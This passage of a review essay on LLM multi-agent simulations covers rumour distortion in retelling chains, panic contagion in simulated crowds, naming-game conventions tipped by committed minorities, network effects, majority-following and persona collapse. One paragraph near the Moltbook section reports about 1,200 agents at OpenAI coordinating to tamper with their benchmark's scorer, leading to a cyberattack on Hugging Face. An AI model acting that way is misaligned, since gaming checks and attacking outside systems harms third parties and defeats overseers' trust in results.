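An argument's survival also depended on what else was in the text. In a text with four arguments about allowing apartment buildings, the environmental argument kept 14% of its key ideas after 100 steps, compared with 34% on its own. Across two topics, combining arguments reduced the share of key ideas kept by an average of 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, though with only eight arguments this difference was not statistically significant. Adding reasons to a message may therefore make the weaker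 ones less likely to survive.

Some emotions lasted much better than others. Social media posts that began as angry were still mainly angry in 94% of chains, but posts that began with disgust kept it in only 4% and usually shifted to hope or anxiety. Anxiety lasted through 100 retellings in 96% of chains, but that figure fell to 27% when the model was then told to share the text with a human reader instead of another agent.

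These chains are simpler than a simulated town. The agents had no personas or memories, each heard the message once from one source, and all used the same model. The instruction to share "the important parts" also encourages them to cut details. Few messages in a small town would pass through 100 agents, so the early steps, when hedges and quotations disappear, matter most. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studies chains in which models repeatedly translate a document into other languages and back, and argues that the same distortion may occur in any repeated generation task.

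*The PIMMUR Principles* reran an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents had to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", and found that the meaning drifted significantly faster without the request for accuracy. The test covered 20 texts, with five runs each, and used embeddings to compare each retelling's meaning with the original. The paper found no significant difference between giving no instruction and telling agents to be "as inaccurate as possible", but that comparison came close to significance (P = 0.079), so it is poor evidence that the two are equivalent.

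The accuracy instruction is a flaw in a simulation of human rumours because it determines part of the result in advance, but an operator who wants AI agents to relay a message can use it to raise p easily.

### Panic in a simulated crowd

Emotions can also spread without a verbal message. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) studied this in a crowd of agents that perceive one another's faces, gestures, movements and sounds, such as screams or laughter. Durupinar did not compare the agents with real crowds.

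About every 3.5 seconds, the program gives the model a description of what an agent perceives, along with the agent's personality, situation, recent memories and current feeling. The feeling is represented by two numbers from −1 to 1, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the agent is). The model returns a new target for each number and chooses the agent's outward behaviour. The program then moves the feeling halfway to the target. No code copies a feeling from one agent to another. Most of the experiments used gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

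| Scene | Agents | Seeded agents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm plaza | 10 | None | Feelings stayed near neutral |
| Concert | 14 | 1 elated | Average valence rose from 0.11 to 0.52 |
| Evacuation | 24 | 1 panicked | Average arousal rose from 0.24 to 0.69 |
| Standing line | 26 | 4 panicked | Panic spread outward from the seeded agents |
| Contested gate | 18 | 0, 2 or 4 angry | Anger or fear spread, depending on personality |

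The spread is clearest in the standing line, where agents wait in a lane 80 metres long with an initially panicked group at one end. Durupinar counted an agent as panicked when its valence was below 0 and its arousal above 0.35. Over 30 runs, panic moved along the lane at about 1 metre per second. Of the agents that started within 12 metres of that group, 97% panicked at some point. The share fell to 69% in the next 12 metres, then to 31%, 21% and 15% farther along. Panic reached 63% of the line on average, with a range of 19% to 100% across runs.

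In a control experiment, Durupinar tested whether the agents were reacting to one another by running the same 20 crowds with agents able to perceive all of one another's signals, only one kind, or none. The agents still produced every signal in each condition.

| Signals agents could perceive | Share of time non-seeded agents were panicked |
|---|---|
| All | 60% |
| Voice only | 48% |
| Gestures only | 31% |
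| Movement only | 17% |
| Faces only | 16% |
| None | 9% |

The fall from 60% to 9% is strong evidence that panic passed between agents. Voices spread the most panic, mainly because agents could hear them from any direction, and loud ones from up to 20 metres away, but could see only 8 metres. In their recorded reasoning, agents took a shielding gesture as a sign of danger nearby, but a fearful face as a sign of how someone else felt.

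Durupinar also estimated a version of R for panic, using an evacuation in which agents gathered in a safe area afterwards. The panicked share rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at an average of 22%, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 76%. Unlike an agent that has heard some news, a panicked agent can calm down and panic again, so Durupinar fitted an epidemic model without immunity. In this model, R is the number of agents that one panicked agent would alarm in a calm crowd before calming down. The median R was 1.4, and R was above 1 in 19 of 20 runs.

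This estimate is less reliable than the control experiment's result. Evacuating a building is alarming in itself, but the model attributes all new panic to other agents. It also couldn't reproduce both the early peak and the later plateau with one set of parameter values.

Personality had a large effect even without a seeded agent. Durupinar simulated an evacuation with an ambiguous alarm and varied the crowd's average neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents were panicked 30% of the time at an average of 0.3, 83% at 0.6 and 92% at 0.9. Adding calm, reassuring agents to an ordinary crowd with one panicked member had a much smaller effect. The others were panicked 77% of the time with no calm agents, 75% with two and 69% with four.

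Personality also determined which emotion spread at the contested gate, where a crowd had to squeeze through a narrow opening. In a disagreeable crowd, adding four angry provocateurs raised the share of observations with signs of anger from 31% to 54%. In an ordinary crowd, adding them mainly spread fear. The share with signs of fear rose from 30% to 45%, while the share with signs of anger rose only from 8% to 14%.

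The results also depended on the language model. When Durupinar repeated the standing line with gpt-4o-mini, no agent outside the seeded group panicked in any of 20 runs. The seeded agents had the same starting feelings and anxious personalities as before but showed alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% under Gemini. As Durupinar points out, the other agents never saw any panic, so these runs can't show whether they would have caught it.

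## Shared conventions, organised minorities and group size

A convention, such as driving on the left, is a shared way of acting that agents keep because the others keep it. This makes it harder to start than a piece of news, which can spread even if only one agent knows it at first. How easily a designer can establish or replace a convention depends on how many agents already follow it and whom they meet.

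### Agreeing on a word without a leader

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied conventions with the naming game, which researchers had already used with human groups. The agents have no town, jobs or personas, and they don't stand in for people. Each interaction has five steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
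2. It gives the model a prompt for each agent, containing the rules, the allowed names in random order, and the choices and points from that agent's last five interactions.
3. The model picks a name for each agent without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both memories and drops anything older than five interactions.

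The prompt describes a two-player game and does not mention a wider population. No agent is trying to get the group to agree, so if the whole population settles on one name, that agreement is emergent behaviour.

In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured time in population rounds, each with as many pairwise interactions as there are agents, so an agent plays twice per round on average. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15, but Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

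This happens because of how the agents respond to success and failure. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. An agent using the more common letter gets more matches and so switches less often, which makes that letter more common still.

### A preference that no single agent has

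If agents have no preference between Q and M, each letter should win about half the runs. But M won all 40 runs with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet when Flint Ashery and colleagues tested agents with empty memories, no model showed a statistically significant preference for either letter. (Claude's result could be luck, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.)

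The bias in Llama 3.1 was traced to agents that had twice failed to match their partner's letter. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the chance of choosing M at the third interaction was 56%. Later interactions enlarged this small advantage until M became dominant.

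Testing a single fresh agent would not have revealed the bias. It also appeared with two other prompt styles and with names made of random characters, so the letters themselves can't fully explain it.

### How many committed agents it takes

A committed minority is a group of agents that never changes its choice and tries to change everyone else's. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added agents that always played the other. Their partners were not told which agents these were. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the convention. The stronger letter is M, which tends to win when agents start with empty memories.

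| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. It varied between language models. Claude had the least clear preference for M and was the only model with equal thresholds in both directions. With Llama 2, the group trying to overturn M had to make up two-thirds of the population, so it was no longer a minority.

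The zero for Llama 3.1 means the population abandoned Q without any committed agents. A designer who added one agent promoting M might therefore have credited that agent with a change that would have happened anyway.

The thresholds are approximate. Most come from ten runs with a limit of 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might succeed with more time. Llama 3 had only three runs, a shorter memory and a different time limit, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

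Critics have suggested that the models learned the naming game from their training text and are reproducing its published outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a model following a script towards a fixed letter would have kept to that letter despite the committed agents. This is a good argument against a scripted winner, but training may still have taught the models a general habit of copying a partner after a mismatch.

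### Larger populations leave less to chance

Live calls to a model are too expensive for very large naming games, but an agent that chooses between two names and remembers five interactions has only 1,365 possible memory states. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded the model's choice probabilities for each state and had simulated agents draw their choices from this table. These simulations closely matched runs with live models.

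They used eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "White" and "African". For that pair, GPT-4o showed no initial preference, but the share of runs that ended on "African" rose steadily with the number of agents:

| Agents | Runs ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small population, a few chance matches at the start can lead the agents to settle on either word. These chance effects largely cancel out in a large population, so the slight bias in the agents' responses decides the outcome. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) similarly found that larger populations suppress random drift in the choice of a name.

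The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Adding agents could also reverse the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The favoured word also varied between models. Given "her" and "his", GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", while Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her".

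A large population is therefore easier to predict but harder to redirect by luck or a small early push. A designer who wants ten agents to adopt the less favoured word can repeat the run until they do. Repetition is useless with 1,000 agents, so the designer has to change the model, the available words or the connections between agents, or add enough committed agents.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of committed agents needed also changes with population size, but levels off in large populations. If the share stays the same, the number of agents needed grows with the population. A threshold of 3% means 30 agents in a population of 1,000 and 30,000 in a million.

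In that study, the names were labels for emotions. For one pair in a DeepSeek population, 3% of agents could move the rest from the first name to the second, but moving them back took more than 63%. No number of committed agents could bring about another change directly, but they could do it by first moving the population to a third name and then to the target.

Fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate name needed a smaller total share of committed agents than the direct route. In a Qwen population, a direct takeover needed 17% of the agents, but a group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third name and then switching to its target. The old convention survived if the group switched too early, and the third name took over if it switched too late. An operator who tests a convention only against direct challenges could therefore overestimate its safety, but an attacker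 would need detailed knowledge of the population to exploit this weakness.

### Who meets whom

In all these games, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. They reused the recorded probabilities from the group-size study for Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

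The share of committed agents needed depended heavily on their position in the network. The table gives the median share among 10,000 agents for two networks, one with hubs (agents with far more links than most) and one with links spread more evenly.

| Position of committed agents | Network with hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

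Hubs may be powerful simply because they take part in more interactions. The program picks a link at random each time, so an agent with ten times as many links plays ten times as often. In the network with hubs, the average agent had 8.64 links, while the best-connected 2.5% had about 55 each and therefore filled about 16% of the places in interactions. The least-connected 35% of agents, with four or five links each, also filled about 16%. All three thresholds in that network therefore correspond to roughly the same share of places.

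This calculation is rough because it uses medians, and the underlying values vary widely. Some conventions held unless nearly all agents were committed. But the calculation suggests that a designer should count how often committed agents interact, not just how many there are. Giving a few of them more conversations might work as well as adding more of them.

The network can also change the outcome when there are no committed agents. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he" and any two could meet, every run ended on "she". When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, 95% of runs ended on "he". A designer could thus reverse a convention without sending the agents any message. However, such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

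For another pair, "young" and "old", Llama agents never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues kept the number of links but reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, agreement disappeared again. Agreement therefore depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly, not only on having few links.

Agents usually took longer to agree in sparse networks, up to 12 times as long with QwQ. For most models, sparse networks also made conventions easier to overturn with randomly placed committed agents. With Llama, however, committed agents typically had to make up 24% of the population to overturn the stronger words when everyone could meet, but 31% when each agent had four neighbours. A safety test that lets all agents meet can therefore overestimate or underestimate how hard a convention is to overturn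 in a sparse network.

### When every agent sees every opinion

Agents in the naming game learn about the population one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (earlier titled *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*), instead showed each agent everyone else's opinion. Half of the agents start with opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, the program picks one agent, shows it the other agents' opinions under random names, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and earn no points.

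De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group with

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

where N is the number of agents, N₊ the number with the first opinion and N₋ the number with the second. An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. They found that the chance of an agent choosing the first opinion closely follows

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

for nearly every model, with GPT-3.5 Turbo the exception. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. With β = 0, it chooses by coin toss. With a very large β, it always joins the larger side.

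Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1.5 then chooses that opinion 65% of the time, and one with a β of 0.8 does so 58% of the time. If all the agents chose again with these probabilities, the expected new value of m would be P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm). Repeating the calculation shows where the group is heading:

| Time everyone has chosen again | m with β = 1.5 | m with β = 0.8 |
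|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Eventually | 0.86 | 0 |

When m is small, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so each repetition multiplies the majority's lead by about β. The lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The lead stops growing when m = tanh(βm), which happens at m ≈ 0.86 for β = 1.5.

An m of 0.86 means agreement but not unanimity, since 7% of agents are still on the other side. Even in a unanimous group, each agent has a roughly e^(−2β) chance of breaking away when it next chooses. With N agents, about N·e^(−2β) would dissent at any time. This number falls below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, which is also the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive for full agreement. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

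Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, β, but for most models the measured force weakened as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which β falls to the threshold. In groups larger than this, full agreement would take impractically long.

| Model | Critical group size | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
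| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 | Not reached |

Simulations fit this pattern. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. In a simulation with 150 Llama 3 agents, the program split any group that failed to agree by opinion, until the groups were small enough to agree. One of these groups, with 25 agents, agreed quickly. The largest group that De Marzo and colleagues timed reaching agreement had 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, and they ran it only once. They inferred the group-size limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its β.

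Critical group size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so much larger groups of newer models may be able to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia also put the critical size for advanced models above 1,000 agents in the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

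The comparison with humans is weaker than the title suggests. It uses Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 relationships, but the agents maintained no relationships. Each agent read a complete list of opinions before choosing, and people who could see such a list might also agree in groups of more than 200. The task also had no correct answer, reward or practical consequence, as ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* points out. Following a majority is easy to defend when k and z are equally good, but the experiment doesn't test whether agents would resist a majority that was wrong.

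The formula also gives an idea of how majority-following affects steering. Suppose a share c of the agents always supports the first opinion and the rest follow the formula. The group then settles where

m = c + (1 − c)·tanh(βm)

If the group starts on the second opinion, it stays there until c is large enough to remove that resting point. This takes about 9% of the agents being committed when β = 1.5 and about 24% when β = 3. Since β usually falls as a group grows, a larger group should be easier for a committed minority to tip but harder to bring to full agreement. These percentages are theoretical and assume that agents treat committed members like any others.

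Population growth seems to have opposite effects in the two games. De Marzo and colleagues put GPT-4o's limit at about 80 agents, yet Passaro and colleagues found that 100,000 agents with GPT-4o's recorded choices always agreed on a word. The information in the prompt probably explains much of the difference. In the naming game, an agent considers at most five past interactions regardless of population size, while in De Marzo's experiment the list of opinions grows with every added agent. But the naming game also differs by including points and memory. Giving De Marzo's agents a random sample of five opinions would show whether the long list weakens their tendency to follow the majority. If it does, a designer could help a large population agree by showing each agent fewer opinions.

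### Herding on simulated social networks

*OASIS* (2024) simulates X and Reddit with agents that are meant to behave like people. It repeats three human studies, on how information spreads, how discussion makes groups more extreme, and the herd effect, in which people follow earlier opinions without thinking for themselves. The herd study tests whether early votes on Reddit comments influence later votes. If agents follow early votes, a designer can steer them by placing a few votes, without writing any messages.

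The simulations ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of agents. Larger groups showed stronger group dynamics and produced more varied and more helpful opinions. But a larger group also contains more personas, so its answers would probably be more varied even if no agent read another's posts. Collecting answers from the same agents in isolation would show whether interaction adds to the variety.

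Agents can also herd more strongly while producing more varied comments. Ten thousand agents may write many different comments and still vote the same way, so a designer who cares about votes should measure them rather than infer agreement or disagreement from the range of comments.

### Moltbook, where the agents have owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, provides evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is a poor test of what agents do by themselves because a post may reflect a person's decision. Human owners choose the agents' models and instructions and can tell them what to post. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, which called Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" after finding an exposed database with millions of access keys.

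*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents on Moltbook received nearly half of all incoming interactions. By the logic of the naming game, a convention should spread more easily if it starts with those agents.

But an agent can receive attention without influencing others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents ignored feedback from the community and did not adapt to those they interacted with. What they posted seemed to depend on their model or initial prompt, not on social contact. No agent kept a leading position for long, and the community had no shared memory of who was influential. The site's average behaviour quickly stabilised, but individual posts remained varied.

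This is consistent with the naming game results. In that game, agents earn points for matching their partner's choice, and each prompt includes the partner's recent choices. Moltbook agents get no such reward for agreeing, and their owners' instructions may keep them on a subject regardless of what others write.

The finding still comes from observation, which makes influence hard to identify. If two connected agents write alike, one may have copied the other, or they may have connected because they were already similar. Agents may also influence each other's smaller choices, such as which word to use, even if the subjects they write about don't change. A much more direct test of influence would be to introduce a new word in randomly chosen communities and compare its later use there with its use in other communities.

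AI agents outside games can coordinate when they have a reason to. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint projects to tamper with the program that scored their benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Unlike most agents on Moltbook, they were working on the same benchmark, so one agent's discovery could help the rest.

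## Loss of diversity among agents

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what agents say, believe or do. It can have three causes. The model may favour one typical answer, the personas may fail to make agents behave differently, or the agents may grow alike by reading one another. Most simulations run every agent on the same model, so the agents may share habits before they interact. On Moltbook, an agent's posts seemed to depend more on its model or initial prompt than on the agents around it. A designer who wants variety needs to know which cause applies, because adding personas won't help if they don't change the model's output.

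### How few agents a thousand can be worth

Suppose 1,000 agents decide whether to pay into the town's bridge fund, and each pays in half of all runs. If they decide independently, the share that pays will be close to 50% in every run. If something pushes them all the same way, it may be 90% in one run and 10% in the next. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of independent agents:

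N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the actual number of agents and ρ is the correlation between two agents' choices, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. If each choice has variance v, the average of N correlated choices has variance v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, and the average of N_eff independent choices has variance v/N_eff. Setting these two variances equal gives the formula.

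| Correlation | 100 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | 10,000 agents are worth | Standard deviation of the paying share, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 points |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 5.2 points |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 16 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 45 points |

If agents' responses have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.8, a thousand agents provide barely more information than one. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. Letting similar agents share one model call saves money, but it sets the correlation within each group to 1.

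*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses the same formula but warns that it doesn't determine the result of every vote. If 1,000 agents all copy a single choice in half of the runs and choose independently in the other half, the correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is about 2. Yet in the independent runs, a majority vote still has the full benefit of 1,000 separate votes.

Agents' choices become correlated when something they have in common, such as the wording of a directive, moves them all in the same direction. Shared habits don't always have this effect. For example, agents that each toss a fair coin have identical habits, but the correlation between their choices is 0.

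### The pull towards a typical answer

An experiment must leave out both personas and interaction to isolate a model's own tendency toward similar answers. The main experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did this, comparing 16 language models with people. Each subject answered open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, while others were rewarded either for giving the same answer as another subject of their kind or for giving a different one.

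With no reward for matching or differing, copies of each of the 16 models agreed with each other more often than people did. When matching was rewarded, copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average and people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, while people agreed only 3.5% of the time, close to the rate of about 3.8% expected if two subjects each picked a letter at random.

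The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy for differing, which is to choose something obscure. They probably failed because copies of a model arrive at the same obscure answer. Raising the temperature reduced agreement, which helped when the task rewarded differing and hurt when it rewarded matching. Instructing the models to list many valid answers and then pick one at random also helped them differ. But people were still better at differing, even when Ballestero and colleagues used extreme temperatures.

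Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, explain this loss of diversity with the "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting text that people are likely to write, which favours common expressions over rare ones. A model playing many people will therefore tend to give the typical response for each. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it by changing the training.

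Their main example is a number-guessing game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess 33. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers in between far less often. These invented guesses show how the average can match while the variance does not:

| Players | Guesses | Mean | Standard deviation |
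|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 5, 12, 20, 28, 33, 33, 45, 50, 62, 76 | 36.4 | 22.2 |
| Ten agents | 33 eight times, 50 twice | 36.4 | 7.2 |

The agents' mean guess equals the people's, but three of the people guessed below the winning number of 24.3 and none of the agents did. Comparing only the means would miss this difference.

Such differences matter most when a few unusual individuals start a change. In Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a protest once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first protests alone, the second follows, and so on until everyone has joined. If all 100 have the average threshold of 49.5, nobody starts. A designer who used the uniform population to test ways of preventing or encouraging the protest would draw the wrong conclusions.

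Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that 14 compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found less variance than among people. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* reports a 20- to 300-fold gap in variance, though its simulations reproduced some large-scale patterns well. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated populations playing a repeated game of cooperation between neighbours on a network also reproduced part of the human result, but they often had a narrower range of cooperativeness and followed different rules when deciding whether to cooperate.

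*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified agents by how they used a shared resource. The same cooperative type accounted for 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all the Llama agents. In human experiments, roughly 30% of people are free riders, who benefit from others' restraint without contributing, but that figure comes from a different game. The agents also had no varied personas, so the result doesn't show how much diversity a designer could add by describing some of them as selfish.

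### When different personas give similar agents

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether detailed personas prevent this loss of diversity. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and personality traits, and removed 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent. Each of eight models then played the remaining 1,144 personas, one at a time. The agents never interacted, so they couldn't have become similar by influencing each other.

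The models completed a personality questionnaire with 44 statements, judged 131 ethical scenarios and wrote three introductions for each persona. Xiao and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. They use the term persona collapse for a population whose members have different personas but behave too much alike. To measure it, they treat each set of 44 answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions:

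- Coverage is the share of the human range that the agents reach. Around each person's point, the researchers draw a sphere that extends to one of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one agent.
- Uniformity measures how evenly the agents spread out. It compares the distance from random points to the nearest agent with the distance from agents to their nearest fellow agent. A value of 0.5 fits a random spread, values near 1 mean tight clusters, and values near 0 mean a regular grid.
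- Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. If agents differed only in how cheerful they were, their points would lie along a line and complexity would be about 1.

They also calculated how many of the five answer options a population effectively uses, as 1/Σp², where p is the share of agents choosing each option. This gives 5 if all options are equally common and 1 if everyone gives the same answer.

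| Population | Coverage | Complexity | Uniformity | Options used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 |
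| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 |

No model matched people on all the measures. Qwen3-4B covered most of the human range but varied in only half as many directions as people did. MiniMax-M2-Her scored very well on uniformity and complexity, but hardly any of its agents resembled a real respondent. Much of its variety may be noise, because three introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas.

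Adding personas to grow the population from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only slowly, and both stayed far below the human values. OASIS reported more varied opinions in larger groups, but a population can produce more distinct comments without coming closer to the range of human behaviour.

The models also used some attributes much more than others. On average, the introductions mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. On the ethical scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the differences between answers. Changing a population's class or politics in the prompts may therefore have little effect on what the agents do.

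Models that follow their personas closely can exaggerate the differences between them. Xiao and colleagues assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of five personality traits, and most models ranked the personas in nearly the right order. But every model that ranked them very accurately separated the "high" and "low" groups by more than 6 standard deviations, and Qwen3-32B separated them by 13.7. The paper compares this with ordinary differences between human groups, where a gap of 2 would count as huge. That benchmark is too strict, since personas labelled "high" and "low" differ by design. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4 standard deviations, so the models still exaggerated the differences, but by less than the paper implies.

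Training a model to play characters did not help either. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on literary characters, which lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. About 84% of its questionnaire answers were the neutral "3". Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B similar training, which lowered coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, built from the same Qwen model with an added reinforcement learning step, reached only 0.38.

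The narrowing is clear only for the personality questionnaire. On the ethical scenarios, CoSER-Llama-8B effectively used 4.27 answer options, up from 2.99 before the training, and the Qwen version also used slightly more than before. It is unclear whether the added variety followed the personas or was just more random. The study leaves out the largest commercial models, and two training procedures are too few to show that persona training always narrows a population.

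Personas can also matter less than the choice of model once agents interact. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, took personas from Moltbook and rotated them between models in simulated social networks of 20 to 40 agents. A classifier using features of an agent's wording could identify its model 92% of the time and its persona 33% of the time. Personas still affected the wording, since guessing would identify the right one only about 2% of the time.

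In networks with four models, an agent's model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and its persona explained 5.6%. In networks with two models, the model explained 10.2% and the persona 8.6%. Roytburg and Ippolito take this as a sign that an agent's model matters more when a network contains more models. The increase may partly reflect which models took part. Every four-model network included both gpt-oss-20b, which attracted the most comments, and Magistral-Small, which attracted the fewest, but only one of the ten possible pairs included both.

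### Growing alike through conversation

In the Smallville simulation, the interests of an agent named Isabella shifted towards whatever other agents suggested, but one case doesn't show that a whole population becomes more alike. To isolate the effect of interaction, an experiment needs a control in which agents reconsider their answers without reading anyone else's.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with two controls in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered test questions alone and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, agents read one another's answers before revising. In one control they reread their own answers, and in the other they read answers to unrelated questions. They measured the variety of a team's answers as the number of equally common answers that would be just as varied.

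On hard arithmetic word problems, 30 agents gave the equivalent of about 6 distinct answers in both control conditions but only 1.8 after a debate, so reading one another's answers removed most of the variety. This loss brought little gain in accuracy, since teams that debated were at most 5 percentage points more accurate than teams that reread their own answers.

The agents had much less diversity to lose on multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, because agreement was already about 0.97 (1 means complete agreement) before any agent had read another's answer. After a debate, 30 agents gave about 1.2 effective answers. Such a low number can be harmless, since agents that all know the correct answer give only one effective answer. A question with four options also can't have more than four effective answers, however independent the agents are.

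Agreement depended mainly on the number of peers an agent read multiplied by the number of rounds. Reading two peers for four rounds had nearly the same effect as reading four peers for two. With 30 agents on the arithmetic problems, agreement was about 0.5 when this product was 2 and about 0.6 when it was 12. Designers can therefore slow convergence by limiting either the number of peers or the number of rounds.

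### Semantic collapse in long conversations

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. They ran three conversations on each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. They use "semantic collapse" to describe conversations that stay within a narrow range of meanings even as the vocabulary grows.

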